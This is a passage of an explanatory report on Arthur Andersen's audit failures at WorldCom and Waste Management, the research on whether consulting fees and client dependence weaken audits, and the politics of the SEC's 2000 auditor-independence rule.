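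Two other ratings improved, and Thornburgh found no explanation for either change in Andersen's working papers. Andersen rated the managers' integrity "low" in 1998 but "good" in the following years. It called the company's accounting policies "aggressive" in 1999 but "conservative" in 2000 and 2001, when the fraud was much larger.

The SEC found that Dick also knew that Bernard Ebbers, the chief executive, had a personal motive for fraud. Ebbers had borrowed heavily against his WorldCom shares. As their price fell, his lenders demanded more security, and WorldCom guaranteed more than $200 million of his debt. The 2001 working papers did not list this pressure as a fraud risk, and Dick did not change the audit plan to address it.

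In June 2001 Andersen's audit team brainstormed ways WorldCom's managers might falsify the accounts. Its ideas included improperly capitalizing expenses and using "top-side" entries, which head office makes after the business units have closed their books for the quarter. WorldCom was already using the two in combination. The team judged these frauds unlikely and concluded, without checking, that its existing tests would catch them, but those tests were based on the assumption that all capital spending came from approved projects.

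The subject came up again in a risk discussion in December 2001. Handwritten notes from the discussion include a question about manual journal entries, "How deep are we going?", and a suggestion to take a surprise look at them. Beresford and colleagues found no sign that anyone followed up.

Andersen apparently never told the audit committee that it considered WorldCom a maximum-risk client, though Thornburgh noted that no rule required it to. The audit partner wrote in a memo that Andersen had discussed its "business risk model" with the committee, but the members did not remember this and their minutes do not mention it. The committee met for as little as three to five hours a year and did not seem to understand how Andersen's audit differed from a traditional one. If Andersen had told the members plainly that WorldCom was a maximum-risk client, they might have asked for more testing.

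### Refusals and altered documents

Andersen repeatedly asked for access to WorldCom's general ledger, the computerized record of all the company's accounting entries, and WorldCom repeatedly refused. Myers wrote in April 1999 that "we fought" Andersen over this for two years. Beresford and colleagues found that most of the improper top-side entries were easy to see in the ledger.

They found hundreds of huge entries without proper support. On 21 July 2000, for example, WorldCom's accountants reduced the reserves for international line costs by exactly $334,000,000, and on 17 July 2001 they recorded exactly $560,000,000 of line costs as assets. The only support for a $239 million entry was a sticky note with the amount written on it. Real bills rarely add up to an exact number of millions, so the round figures alone were reason to ask where the entries came from.

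Andersen asked WorldCom every quarter for a list of significant top-side entries, but its working papers contain no such list. They record a January 2000 meeting at which a WorldCom manager went through the previous year's entries, after which Andersen noted nothing unusual. According to the SEC, Dick relied for the 2001 audit on the managers' assurance that there were no significant top-side entries.

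WorldCom also controlled which employees the auditors could meet. Myers and Stephanie Scott, the vice president of financial reporting, reviewed much of the information that went to Andersen and turned down some requests for interviews. Andersen never spoke to Ronald Lomenzo, who oversaw international line costs and had objected to some of the reserve releases. One employee recalled Andersen's audit partner saying he would have liked to talk to Lomenzo. Yates reportedly threatened to throw another employee out of the window if he showed certain figures to the auditors.

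Under GAAS, such restrictions were possible signs of fraud. Andersen accepted them anyway and did not complain to the audit committee. Every quarter, Ebbers, Sullivan, Myers and Scott also told Andersen in a letter that they had made all financial records available. Andersen knew this was untrue, because WorldCom had refused it access to the ledger.

Some of the documents Andersen did receive were misleading. After the third quarter of 2001, WorldCom's staff prepared a special version of the monthly revenue report for the auditors. The original showed $299 million of revenue that head office had recorded outside the sales regions, much of it in large, round amounts added after the quarter ended. The staff moved $211 million of this into the regions' figures and spread it over three months to remove the jump in September. Scott told investigators that she was correcting mistakes in how the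 company had classified the revenue. But the staff who made the changes called their version the "Special MonRev", and WorldCom's executives continued to use the original. The staff did the same after the fourth quarter.

WorldCom had misled the auditors in a similar way over its 2000 accounts. In October 2000, Andersen began asking for a schedule of the reserves WorldCom held against billing adjustments. One reserve had a negative balance of $17.4 million because WorldCom had released more than it contained. More than three months later, WorldCom sent a version that combined this reserve with one from MCI, a carrier it had bought in 1998. Combining them reduced the negative balance to $4.2 million. Andersen asked about the smaller figure and decided it was immaterial.

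Andersen also made evasion easier by giving WorldCom its test procedures in advance. In August 2001, Scott sent Myers a copy of the plan for auditing capital spending, which covered the construction accounts where WorldCom had put the line costs from the first two quarters. Within days, the property accounting staff began moving the first quarter's $544 million out of those accounts and into ten new "assets" of exactly $54.4 million each, labeled "SS Capacity" after Scott Sullivan. They moved the second quarter's $560 million in September, before Andersen did its testing in October and November.

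### The warning from Britain

Andersen did receive one direct warning. In April 2000, after WorldCom's European business closed its books for the first quarter, accountants at the US headquarters released $33.6 million of the European business's line cost reserves. Steven Brabbs, a finance director in Britain, could find no support for the entry, and Myers and Yates told him only that Sullivan had ordered it. He refused to put it in the British company's official accounts.

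By October Brabbs had told Andersen's British auditors, who told their American colleagues that local managers considered the reserves too low by this amount. The manager of the US audit team raised the matter with WorldCom's headquarters. He wrote in brief notes that the entry was related to some unusual charges and that WorldCom "forgot to tell us during the year". Beresford and colleagues found no evidence that he asked for any documents. Myers reprimanded Brabbs for talking to the auditors.

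The sum was small compared with the $243.3 million that Andersen treated as material for 2000. But Thornburgh reported that Andersen intended to propose a correction for any error above about $19.5 million, and this entry was well over that. The entry also showed that headquarters could change a business unit's results after the quarter had ended, without documents and over the objections of the person responsible for the accounts. WorldCom had failed to mention it to Andersen, even though Andersen had asked for entries of this kind. The obvious next step was to look for others. WorldCom had reduced its line costs by nearly $2.9 billion through improper entries that year.

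According to the SEC, Dick knew about the British entry when he led the 2001 audit. He therefore knew that WorldCom's managers had overridden its controls, yet he planned an audit that relied on those controls.

### Cynthia Cooper's audit

WorldCom's own internal auditors found the capitalized line costs in less than three weeks. Cynthia Cooper, who led the department, was in a weak position to investigate Sullivan because she reported to him on most matters. Her staff mainly looked for ways to make the business more efficient and left the accounts to Andersen. Few of them had full access to the ledger. When they began reviewing line costs in July 2001, Myers had told the employee in charge of the accounting system's security not to let them see head office's adjustments.

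WorldCom's internal auditors had already missed the fraud once. In December 2001 they received a chart of capital spending that attributed $2.3 billion to "Corporate", almost as much as the $2.9 billion attributed to the group that ran the network. One of them asked what the money was for. Soon afterward someone revised the chart to remove most of it, and the final audit report explained the omission in a footnote that mentioned line costs. The internal audit department was not auditing the financial statements and did not pursue the question.

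In early 2002, Cooper read some of Andersen's working papers and noticed that the reserve for bad debts in the wireless business had the wrong sign, which made the amounts customers owed look too large. Andersen's engagement manager told her not to worry because WorldCom's total reserves were adequate, but she saw no evidence that Andersen had tested this. Sullivan and his staff had given the same answer to employees who objected to the releases.

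In late May 2002, a month after Ebbers resigned, Cooper brought forward a second audit of capital spending and widened it to include the accounting. The discovery then came quickly:

- On 29 May the director of financial planning told her team that "prepaid capacity" explained some of the differences between the company's reports on capital spending. He put it at about $800 million a quarter.
- In early June Myers questioned whether the audit was worthwhile. About a week later Sullivan told Cooper that prepaid capacity meant capitalized line costs, and asked her to wait until the third quarter. She refused.
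- Gene Morse, one of her managers, gained access to the computerized journal entries and quickly found a prepaid capacity entry because it was so large and round.
- On 17 June Cooper and a colleague asked the accountant who had made the entry to explain it. She sent them to Yates, who sent them to Myers. Myers admitted that he had no support for the entries.
- On 25 June WorldCom announced that it had wrongly moved $3.852 billion from line costs to assets.

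Robert Pierson, who worked in WorldCom's operations group, independently found the same entries that May. He said it took him about ten minutes once he had access to the ledger.

Andersen would probably have caught the fraud if it had insisted on seeing the ledger, but it would also have needed to search for large manual entries and refuse to accept an explanation without documents. Its response to the British warning gives some reason to doubt that it would have refused. Morse, by contrast, knew what he was looking for, and Cooper could walk into Myers's office and ask about it. Cooper also had support that a lone employee would have lacked. KPMG had replaced Andersen that spring, and both its lead partner and the chairman of the audit committee encouraged her to continue.

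Andersen's representatives joined an audit committee meeting by telephone on 24 June. They agreed that the accounting broke GAAP, and Andersen withdrew its opinion on the 2001 accounts.

### Andersen's defense

Dick told Congress in July 2002 that Andersen had missed the capitalized costs partly because WorldCom never gave it the top-side entries. He said he was confident in the audit partly because Andersen's software had not indicated a need for more work.

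The claim that Andersen was deceived is much stronger for WorldCom than for Enron. Sullivan and Myers both told KPMG's partner that they had kept the capitalized costs from Andersen. WorldCom's staff altered reports and moved the false assets out of the accounts that Andersen was about to test. Even a careful auditor might have missed some of this.

But Andersen's duty covered fraud as well as honest error, and people who commit fraud can be expected to lie to their auditors. Andersen also knew it was missing evidence. WorldCom had refused its request for the ledger, and Andersen had learned from Britain that WorldCom had left out at least one top-side entry. The team already had both the $4.1 billion and $6.4 billion figures, so deception does not explain why it failed to compare them.

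The SEC took this view in its April 2008 order against Dick. It found that he had not shown enough care or skepticism and had not obtained enough evidence to support Andersen's opinion. It barred him from practicing before the agency but allowed him to apply for reinstatement after four years, a longer wait than it gave any of the three Enron partners who received similar orders. It accused none of the four of fraud.

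*Third and Final Report of Dick Thornburgh, Bankruptcy Court Examiner* (2004) concluded that WorldCom had potential claims against Andersen for negligence and breach of contract over its audits for 1999 through 2001. The report also identified claims against WorldCom's investment bank for helping Ebbers breach his duties to the company, but no such claims against Andersen. Batson, by contrast, had thought a jury could infer that Andersen knew of wrongdoing by Enron's officers.

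Beresford and colleagues found no sign that Andersen knew about the capitalized line costs or, except for the British entry, about the large releases of reserves. Andersen did learn of several questionable revenue items. The investigators saw only some of the auditors' files and did not have their testimony, so they could have missed a suspicion that nobody put in the working papers.

### What WorldCom paid

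WorldCom paid Andersen about $64 million from 1999 through 2001. About 12 percent of this, $7.8 million, was for auditing the parent company's accounts. Another $6.6 million was for audits required by law in other countries, and about $50 million was for consulting, tax work and support in lawsuits. For 2001 Andersen charged WorldCom $2 million for roughly 15,000 hours of audit work. It had charged Enron about $25 million for auditing the year before, although the two figures may not cover the same kinds of work.

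Andersen told WorldCom's audit committee in May 1999 that the audit cost more than it billed, and called the difference a "continuing investment" in WorldCom. The audit fees fell short of Andersen's internal targets, but a senior officer approved keeping the client. In 2000, WorldCom was among Andersen's 20 largest clients by fees and the largest client of its office in Jackson, Mississippi. In a proposal for that year's audit, Andersen called the company a "flagship client" and a "Crown jewel", and described itself as "a committed member" of WorldCom's team.

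Andersen was losing money on the audit, so it had a reason to spend fewer hours on the work, as well as the usual reason to avoid confronting a valuable client. Thornburgh thought Andersen's relationship with WorldCom may have shaped how it responded to warning signs. But no investigator reported a document showing that an auditor dropped a test to save money or stopped asking for the ledger to protect the consulting fees.

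The fees explain some of the failures better than others. An auditor who wants to keep a client may well stop asking for the ledger, and may decide not to tell the audit committee about the refusal. But Andersen had little to gain from sampling the wrong list of projects or misusing its own software, and an auditor with no financial interest in pleasing WorldCom could have made both mistakes.

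## Do consulting fees and important clients make audits worse in general?

Enron and WorldCom paid Andersen well and received bad audits, but many companies pay their auditors well without a scandal. To find out whether high fees lead to worse audits in general, researchers compare hundreds or thousands of companies. This became much easier in the United States in early 2001, when a new SEC rule made companies disclose what they paid their auditors for audit and non-audit services.

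Outsiders cannot observe how good an audit was, so each study uses a stand-in for quality. Three are common:

- Discretionary accruals. Accruals are the gap between a company's profit and its operating cash flow. Researchers estimate how large a gap the company's sales growth and equipment would normally produce, and treat the rest as the result of managers' choices. If profit exceeds cash flow by $30 million and the normal gap is $20 million, the discretionary part is $10 million. A large figure suggests that the auditor gave managers a free hand.
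- Going-concern opinions, in which the auditor warns of substantial doubt that the company will survive another year. A lenient auditor would issue fewer of them.
- Restatements of accounts that the auditor had approved.

### Consulting fees

*The relation between auditors' fees for nonaudit services and earnings management* (Frankel, Johnson and Nelson, 2002) studied the first fee disclosures, which about 3,000 companies filed between February and June 2001. Companies that paid more for non-audit services had larger discretionary accruals. They were also more likely to meet or narrowly beat analysts' forecasts, which can mean that managers adjusted the accounts. Shares in companies with unexpectedly high non-audit fees tended to do worse than their peers' shares on the day of disclosure. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Effect of Nonaudit Fees on Accounting Practices*, the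 researchers called this "modest evidence" that investors wanted compensation for a riskier audit.

Companies that paid more for the audit itself, by contrast, showed fewer signs of managed earnings. This is some evidence against the idea that auditors give in to the clients who pay them most. But consulting may have been more profitable than auditing, or higher audit fees may have paid for more checking.

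The main weakness of the study is that companies choose how much consulting to buy. A company that is growing fast or changing its business may hire more consultants and also have unusual accruals, even if its auditor isn't lenient. Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003), in *Do nonaudit services compromise auditor independence?*, repeated the tests on a sample of similar size but adjusted each company's accruals for its performance. Their results on accruals differed from those of Frankel and colleagues, and they found no statistically significant link between fees and meeting analysts' forecasts. However, the adjustment can hide some manipulation, because a company that inflates its profit looks like a high performer and is compared with other high performers.

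DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non–Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, studied more than 1,000 financially distressed companies. They found no significant link between non-audit, audit or total fees and whether the auditor issued a going-concern opinion, a warning that the company might not survive. *Audit fees, nonaudit fees, and auditor reporting on stressed companies* also found no link with non-audit fees among distressed manufacturers. In that study, companies with higher audit fees were more likely to receive a warning, perhaps because auditors do more work for a client in trouble and charge for it.

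These results are reassuring about one narrow decision, whether to warn that a company may go bankrupt. An auditor who gives no warning before a bankruptcy can expect a lawsuit within a year or so, which is a strong reason to be strict. The risk is more distant when a company has doubtful accounting but appears healthy.

Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004), in *Auditor Independence, Non‐Audit Services, and Restatements*, separated fees by type of service, using data for 1995 to 2000. They compared 382 companies that restated their earnings with 443 similar companies that did not, according to *Study: Tax Work Doesn't Compromise Auditor Objectivity*, a news summary of the research. Companies that bought tax services from their auditor were less likely to restate. Restatements were not significantly more common among companies that paid their auditor to design financial computer systems or do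 internal auditing, two services that critics of the audit firms had singled out. They were more common among companies that paid more for unspecified services.

An auditor who prepares a company's tax returns learns a lot about its finances, which could explain the better result for tax work. But careful companies may also be more likely to hire their auditor for that work. The result for unspecified services is harder to interpret because the category could include almost anything. Andersen's advice on structuring Enron's SPEs might well have been counted there. Restatements also reflect only the errors that someone found. If consulting made an auditor less willing to reopen old accounts, it could reduce the number of restatements while making the accounts worse.

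An average can also hide a harmful effect in a minority of companies. Knowledge at Wharton's *Do accountants who act as consultants take greater care or cut corners* describes research by David Larcker on more than 5,000 annual audits from 2000 and 2001. In the version he published with Scott Richardson in 2004, companies that paid higher fees generally had smaller accruals. A larger share of non-audit fees was associated with larger accruals in only about 8.5 percent of the sample. These companies tended to be small, with fewer independent directors and fewer institutional shareholders. Enron did not fit that description, so the finding doesn't explain that case. It does suggest that weak oversight and consulting fees may do harm together when neither does much alone.

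*Are auditors compromised by nonaudit services?*, a review of 40 years of research, found "no smoking gun" linking non-audit services to failed audits. It also concluded that these services can make auditors look less independent, and that companies paying large non-audit fees had lower share prices. If investors distrust such an audit, the company's share price may suffer even when the auditor did nothing wrong.

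### Large clients of local offices

Andersen's Houston office depended on Enron far more than the firm as a whole did. *Does Size Matter?* (Reynolds and Francis, 2000) tested whether such dependence makes local offices lenient. Reynolds and Francis used the letterhead on each audit report to identify the office that signed it. Their sample covered 499 offices of the largest audit firms and 6,747 client companies for the 1996 financial year. Each office had between 1 and 139 publicly traded clients.

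Companies did not yet disclose fees in 1996, so Reynolds and Francis estimated each client's importance from its sales. They divided the logarithm of its sales by the sum of the logarithms for all of the audit office's public clients. They then tested whether a client's importance affected going-concern opinions and accruals.

The test of going-concern opinions covered 2,439 companies with a loss or negative operating cash flow, of which 224 had received a warning. More important clients were more likely to receive a warning, after allowing for their finances. The coefficient implies that a client whose share of the office was ten percentage points higher had about 13 percent higher odds of a warning. The result narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.06).

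The accruals test covered 4,952 companies and gave a clearer result (p = 0.0001). Clients whose share was ten percentage points higher had discretionary accruals that were smaller by about 0.4 percent of assets, where the average was 8.7 percent of assets. Accruals also varied less among important clients. Reynolds and Francis concluded that auditors were stricter with important clients because a failed audit of a prominent company would lead to larger litigation losses and more damage to their reputations.

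Francis sent the paper to the SEC in September 2000, when the agency was considering a ban on consulting for audit clients, and told it that he had found no evidence that dependence on fees made auditors lenient. His professorship was named for KPMG, one of the firms the ban would have affected. The sample was large, and the result held when the researchers left out the smallest and largest offices. But the measure of importance works poorly for a client like Enron. It uses the logarithm of sales, which compresses large differences, so a company with $100 billion in sales counts as only 1.6 times as important as one with $100 million. A client's score therefore depends mostly on how many other public clients the office has.

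The score therefore partly measures the size of the office, which has its own effect. *The effect of big four office size on audit quality*, a later study, found that clients of larger offices had smaller abnormal accruals and received more going-concern opinions, even after allowing for each client's relative size. Auditors in larger offices have more colleagues to consult and more experience with public companies. Larger offices also depend less on any one client, which may explain part of the finding.

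### What the measures would have missed at Enron and WorldCom

The usual proxies for audit quality would have been poor at detecting the two frauds. Studies of going-concern opinions start with companies that look distressed. Enron and WorldCom reported profits and positive operating cash flow, so their false accounts would have kept them out of Reynolds and Francis's sample.

Accruals would not have helped much either. They measure the gap between profit and operating cash flow, and Enron inflated both. For 1999 it originally reported net income of $893 million and operating cash flow of $1.2 billion, a gap of only about $300 million for one of the country's largest companies. Prepays and Project Nahanni had made the profits look as if they were turning into cash.

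WorldCom raised both its profit and its operating cash flow by recording line costs as assets, because companies report spending on assets separately from operating cash flow. The made-up company that capitalized $100 million of line costs would raise its profit by $90 million and its operating cash flow by $100 million, so the gap between them would change by only $10 million.

Restatements would have captured Enron and WorldCom, but only after the companies had admitted the errors. The statistical studies are better evidence about ordinary differences in auditors' strictness than about the rare audit failures that ruin investors. Fees could have a strong effect in a few disastrous cases even if their average link to accruals is weak.

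### Waste Management

Andersen had an earlier major audit failure with a valued client, Waste Management, a garbage company near Chicago. In February 1998 the company admitted that it had overstated its pre-tax earnings by $1.43 billion, which was then the largest correction in the SEC's history. The SEC's *In the Matter of Arthur Andersen LLP* (2001) describes what Andersen had known.

The fraud was simple compared with Enron's. The company postponed expenses, for example by assuming that its trucks and containers would keep more of their value. Andersen's staff found many of the improper practices between 1989 and 1992. Each year the audit team calculated some of the errors and asked the company to correct them, but the company refused.

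| Year | Uncorrected errors Andersen calculated | Share of income, by Andersen's measure that year | Net income first reported | Net income after restatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | $128 million | 12 percent | $453 million | $289 million |
| 1994 | $163 million | 11.7 percent | $784 million | $628 million |
| 1995 | $67 million | under 8 percent | $604 million | $340 million |
| 1996 | $105 million | 7.2 percent | $192 million | loss of $39 million |

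Andersen's manual required the engagement partner, Robert Allgyer, to consult senior partners when the errors exceeded 8 percent of income, and he did so for 1993. The practice director and the head of the Chicago audit division decided that most of the errors had arisen in earlier years and that the new ones alone were too small to matter. If a company had $90 million of old errors and added $10 million of new ones, for example, the partners' method would compare only the $10 million with that year's profit. The preferred method in Andersen's manual was to count the full $100 million.

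The firm's managing partner agreed to an unqualified opinion. Around the same time, the head of the audit division approved a form rating Waste Management a "moderate" risk, although he had earlier considered it high-risk. In return, Waste Management's executives signed a list of steps to improve the accounting and write off the old errors, typically over five to seven years, but they did not keep the agreement. A year later, the partners asked one another whether the company had "taken the pill" yet, and again approved the accounts.

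In 1995 the company made a one-time gain of $160 million on an exchange of investments and used it to offset an equal amount of unrelated expenses and old errors, without telling investors. Andersen's team knew that this broke GAAP. The practice director allowed it anyway, reasoning that the amount was immaterial, although it equaled 10 percent of pre-tax income. The offset reduced the uncorrected errors from 13.9 percent of pre-tax income to below the 8 percent threshold. The SEC's case against the company's officers, *Dean L. Buntrock, Phillip B. Rooney, James E. Koenig, Thomas C. Hau*, put the total they hid this way at about $490 million.

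Andersen's audit partner for Waste Management, Allgyer, had a personal interest in what his client paid, and comparable evidence is missing for Enron. Waste Management capped Andersen's audit fee in 1991 but let the firm earn more from "special work". Over the next seven years Andersen billed the company's headquarters about $7.5 million for auditing and $11.8 million for other services, and Andersen Consulting billed another $6 million. Allgyer was also the marketing director of Andersen's Chicago office, and his job was to sell extra services to audit clients. Andersen considered its billings to Waste Management when it set his pay, though his largest raise, in 1996, owed much to a job offer from another company and to new work he had won from a public agency.

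Allgyer's pay cannot explain why partners above him agreed. The managing partner could stop any audit report and was responsible for the reputation of the whole firm. Andersen's expert on the waste industry also agreed to one of the improper treatments, while the PSG opposed the Houston partners over Enron. Andersen reported some of the errors to the audit committee. It told the directors the amount of the errors for 1993 and complained a year later that managers had not carried out the plan, but it still told shareholders that the accounts were fair.

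Andersen's $7 million settlement was then the largest civil penalty against a Big Five firm, according to CNNfn's *Andersen wrong on audits* (2001). Accountancy Age's *Andersen makes $7m payout to SEC* adds that Andersen was the first Big Five firm to consent to a fraud injunction, a court order not to break the antifraud rules again. Three partners and a regional director accepted temporary bars from practice.

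### Andersen and its rivals

Andersen audited about a fifth of large American public companies, and any firm of that size would have had some failures. Its three notorious audits therefore do not necessarily mean that it was worse than its competitors.

In *Was Arthur Andersen Different?* (2004), Eisenberg and Macey compared how often the large audit firms' clients restated their accounts, using about 1,000 large public companies from 1997 through 2001 and adjusting for client size, region, year and industry. They found no evidence that Andersen's record differed significantly from its rivals'. But a lenient auditor may have fewer restatements because it leaves errors alone. The data also end before WorldCom corrected its accounts, and counting restatements gives a small correction the same weight as an enormous one.

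Andersen's collapse created a way around the first weakness, because it forced all the firm's clients to find new auditors at a time when journalists, investors and regulators were searching them for another Enron. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2014), in *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?*, used this sudden scrutiny to estimate how much fraud normally stays hidden. Their calculation is a ratio:

*Share of fraud normally detected = rate of fraud revealed at other auditors' clients ÷ rate of fraud revealed at Andersen's former clients*

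If investigators exposed fraud at 1 percent of other companies and 3 percent of Andersen's former clients, the estimated detection rate would be one-third. This estimate assumes that fraud was equally common in both groups before the collapse and that the scrutiny exposed all the fraud at Andersen's former clients. If some of it stayed hidden, the true detection rate is lower.

In a 2014 draft, Dyck and colleagues estimated that a quarter of frauds came to light in normal times and that one in seven large public companies was engaged in fraud. In the final version, they estimated that a third of frauds came to light, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 24 to 45 percent, and that about one in ten companies was committing fraud in an average year. They compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies, counting frauds that began before December 2001 and came to light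 by the end of 2003. "Fraud" here includes allegations that companies settled without a court deciding whether anyone had intended to deceive.

The weak point is the assumption that Andersen's clients had no more fraud than its rivals' clients. If Andersen's audits had been worse, more fraud would have accumulated at its clients, and the higher rate of exposure would partly reflect bad auditing. Dyck and colleagues tested this on accounts from 1998 to 2000. Andersen's clients did not look worse on any of eight measures, including two that estimate the likelihood of manipulation from the accounts themselves, whether or not anyone caught it. The difference in exposure rates between the two groups also disappeared from 2004 to 2006, after the special scrutiny had faded.

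Andersen's Houston office, which audited Enron, may have been an exception. In 2009 the accounting researchers Krishnan and Visvanathan found more earnings management among its clients than among those of other Big Five offices in the city. Andersen as a whole was still probably typical of large American auditors. That reflects badly on the other firms, because if two-thirds of frauds normally went undetected, a typical audit did not catch much.

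### Reputation and unconscious bias

Economists argued that paid auditors would be honest anyway, because an audit is valuable to a company only if investors believe it. An audit firm's most valuable asset is therefore its reputation. Linda DeAngelo, an accounting scholar, argued in 1981 that a firm with many clients has more to lose from a scandal than it can gain by pleasing one of them. This argument explains why companies pay more for a well-known auditor, and it predicts the strictness toward important clients that Reynolds and Francis reported. They also cited research from 1990 showing that when the SEC criticized an audit, the responsible office had more trouble keeping and attracting clients than the firm's other offices.

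But reputation did not restrain Andersen's leaders at Waste Management, and the huge restatement there in 1998 did not stop Andersen from approving Enron's accounts for the next three years. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) examined all reported frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. It found that detection depended mainly on a wide range of people, including employees, journalists and industry regulators, rather than on auditors, investors or the SEC. Access to information and financial rewards made people more likely to expose fraud, while reputation seemed a weak motive for everyone except journalists on big stories. These findings count somewhat against the reputation argument, though a list of exposed frauds leaves out those that auditors prevented or quietly made companies correct.

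The reputation argument also assumes that auditors know when they are being lenient. The decision researchers Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore disputed this in *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002), arguing that most bad audits come from unconscious bias, not corruption. People who want a certain conclusion look harder for evidence that supports it and are more critical of evidence that doesn't. Many accounting rules require judgement, which makes this bias more likely to affect an audit. Auditors also review figures that the client has already chosen, and it is easier to accept someone else's doubtful figure than to produce one.

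Small concessions then build on one another. An auditor who accepts a minor error one year must admit that mistake to reject a larger one the next. In a 2006 article with Philip Tetlock and Lloyd Tanlu, Moore and Bazerman called this process "moral seduction". It closely matches what happened at Waste Management, where each approval made a later refusal harder. The SEC described the same problem without referring to psychology, saying that an auditor who gives way must either keep approving false accounts or reveal that its own earlier opinions were wrong.

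Several experiments support the basic idea. Linda Babcock, Loewenstein and two colleagues (1995) had pairs of people negotiate a settlement in a lawsuit over a traffic accident. When participants learned which side they represented before reading the evidence, 28 percent of the pairs failed to agree, compared with 6 percent when they learned it afterward. The bias apparently arose while people were reading, so telling them to be fair at the end may do little.

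Bazerman and colleagues tested something closer to auditing. They gave students identical information about a fictional company for sale, and had some act as the buyer's auditors and others as the seller's. They asked for private estimates of the company's true value and offered a reward for coming close to impartial experts' judgement. The seller's auditors still gave estimates 30 percent higher, on average, than the buyer's auditors did. In another experiment, 139 professional auditors from one of the largest firms judged five ambiguous accounting cases. They were on average 30 percent more likely to find that a company's accounts complied with GAAP if they imagined that the company had hired them than if they imagined working for another company that did business with it.

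The professionals had no fee or promotion at stake, so the effect of a real client could be much larger. It could also be smaller, because nobody would sue them for a wrong answer and no colleague would review their work. In an experiment that Ronald King published in 2002, participants playing auditors also developed a self-serving bias, but it disappeared when they belonged to groups that put social pressure on them to follow a common standard. An audit firm could in principle provide that pressure. Andersen's PSG tried to, but the partners serving Enron overruled it.

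Unconscious bias explains much of the evidence on Andersen better than bribery does. The partners wrote down their doubts in memos and emails, which they probably wouldn't have kept if they had thought of themselves as criminals. Bias explains less well the cases where they knew that the accounts broke GAAP. At Waste Management they calculated the errors themselves, so they could only have deceived themselves about whether the errors were large enough to matter.

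### Consulting, dependence and being chosen by the client

Of three possible causes of bad audits, consulting fees have the weakest support as a general cause. Frankel and colleagues found a link, but it disappeared in tests by Ashbaugh and colleagues, and it doesn't appear in going-concern opinions. Tax work may even improve audits. Consulting may still do harm at companies with weak oversight, or when auditors advise on deals they will later judge, but none of these studies isolated that kind of advice.

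The best-known study of dependence on one client, by Reynolds and Francis, found that audit offices were slightly stricter with important clients. However, its measure could barely distinguish a large client from a dominant one. In the Waste Management case, an audit partner's pay depended partly on what the client spent, during a period when the firm issued false opinions for years. The evidence suggests that large clients do not usually get easier audits from large firms, but that a partner whose career depends on one client is a serious risk.

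The effect of being chosen and paid by the client is the hardest to measure, because nearly every company in these studies chose its own auditor. Reynolds and Francis assumed that auditors are objective with their less important clients and checked whether they treated important ones differently. If being chosen and paid by clients made auditors slightly lenient with all of them, this comparison would not show it. The low rate of fraud detection that Dyck and colleagues estimated is consistent with general leniency, but auditors may also miss fraud because it is hard to find. The experiments on bias isolate the effect of working for one side, but they compare people serving different clients rather than clients' auditors with neutral ones.

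Findings from American audits around 2000 may not hold in other countries, or even in the same country later. *Does Size Still Matter?* (Zhang and Huang, 2025) revisits a 2008 study of audit firm size and quality in China because accounting standards and institutions there had changed so much since. Newer data can update estimates of how consulting and firm size affect audit quality, but they cannot show what happens when someone other than the client picks the auditor. Studying that requires a setting where the method of selection varies, such as the experiment researchers ran with environmental auditors in Gujarat, India.

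## Which changes to hiring, paying and inspecting auditors have worked?

US reforms since 2000 have restricted what auditors may sell to their clients, limited how long a partner can serve the same client, and sent inspectors to check finished audits. Companies still choose and pay their auditors. There is reasonable evidence that inspection makes auditors stricter, but the best evidence on changing who chooses and pays the auditor comes from pollution audits of factories in India.

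### The SEC's rule of 2000

By 1999 the Big Five firms earned about half of their US revenue from management advice and similar services, up from 13 percent in 1981, according to the SEC's *Revision of the Commission's Auditor Independence Requirements*. Only 4.6 percent of companies paid their own auditor more for such advice than for the audit, but that share had more than tripled in two years. In 2000 the SEC, under chairman Arthur Levitt, proposed to stop audit firms from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audited.

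Members of Congress began to object before the proposal came out. In April three leaders of the House Commerce Committee (2000) asked Levitt what studies showed that consulting made auditors less independent, and whether any official finding had blamed consulting for a specific failed audit. They added that his answers would help them decide whether to hold hearings on the SEC's oversight of accounting, which Levitt took as a threat. In a July letter preserved by the SEC Historical Society (2000), House members complained that the proposal contained no evidence of a problem and said the SEC should not rush out a rule just before a new administration took office. Phil Gramm, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, also demanded "hard" evidence, according to Financial Planning's *Auditor Independence Rules Contested*.

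Among the accounting firms, Ernst & Young and PricewaterhouseCoopers supported the SEC, while Andersen, Deloitte & Touche and KPMG did not, according to *Applauding Levitt's Rule on Auditors*. PBS reported that Kenneth Lay, Enron's chairman, also wrote to Levitt, urging him to ease off because Andersen's consulting was extremely important to Enron.

Levitt gave way after Congress pressured him, including by threatening the SEC's funding, according to FRONTLINE's *A Tale of Two Chairmen* (2002). Capital News Service's *Mikulski, Sarbanes Sent Letters Questioning Restrictions on Accounting Firms* (2002) reported that Billy Tauzin, who had signed the April letter, brokered the deal between the SEC and the firms. The final rule of November 2000 banned some services and narrowed the bans on others. For example, an auditor could still value a client's assets unless the result was likely to be material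 to the accounts or the auditor would later have to audit it. New limits on internal auditing did not apply until August 2002, eight months after Enron's bankruptcy.

The rule also made companies disclose what they paid their auditors. Critics in Congress had reasonably demanded evidence that consulting led to bad audits, but almost nobody could provide it while the fees were secret. The disclosures made large studies possible, and those studies have found at most a weak general link between consulting and bad audits. So the critics had a point about consulting, but they were wrong to treat missing data as a sign that there was no problem.

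In a question that got less attention, the April letter's signers asked whether the audit fee itself created an apparent conflict of interest and, if it didn't, why the SEC worried about much weaker ties, such as a few shares owned by a partner's son-in-law. They were defending the auditors, but anyone who thinks the son-in-law's shares matter has to explain why the fee doesn't. Levitt's answer, in FRONTLINE's *Arthur Levitt* (2002), was that audit fees are fairly standard and the auditor's reputation is at stake in every audit, so the danger begins with large consulting fees. Enron, however, paid about $25 million a year for the audit alone.

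### What Sarbanes-Oxley changed

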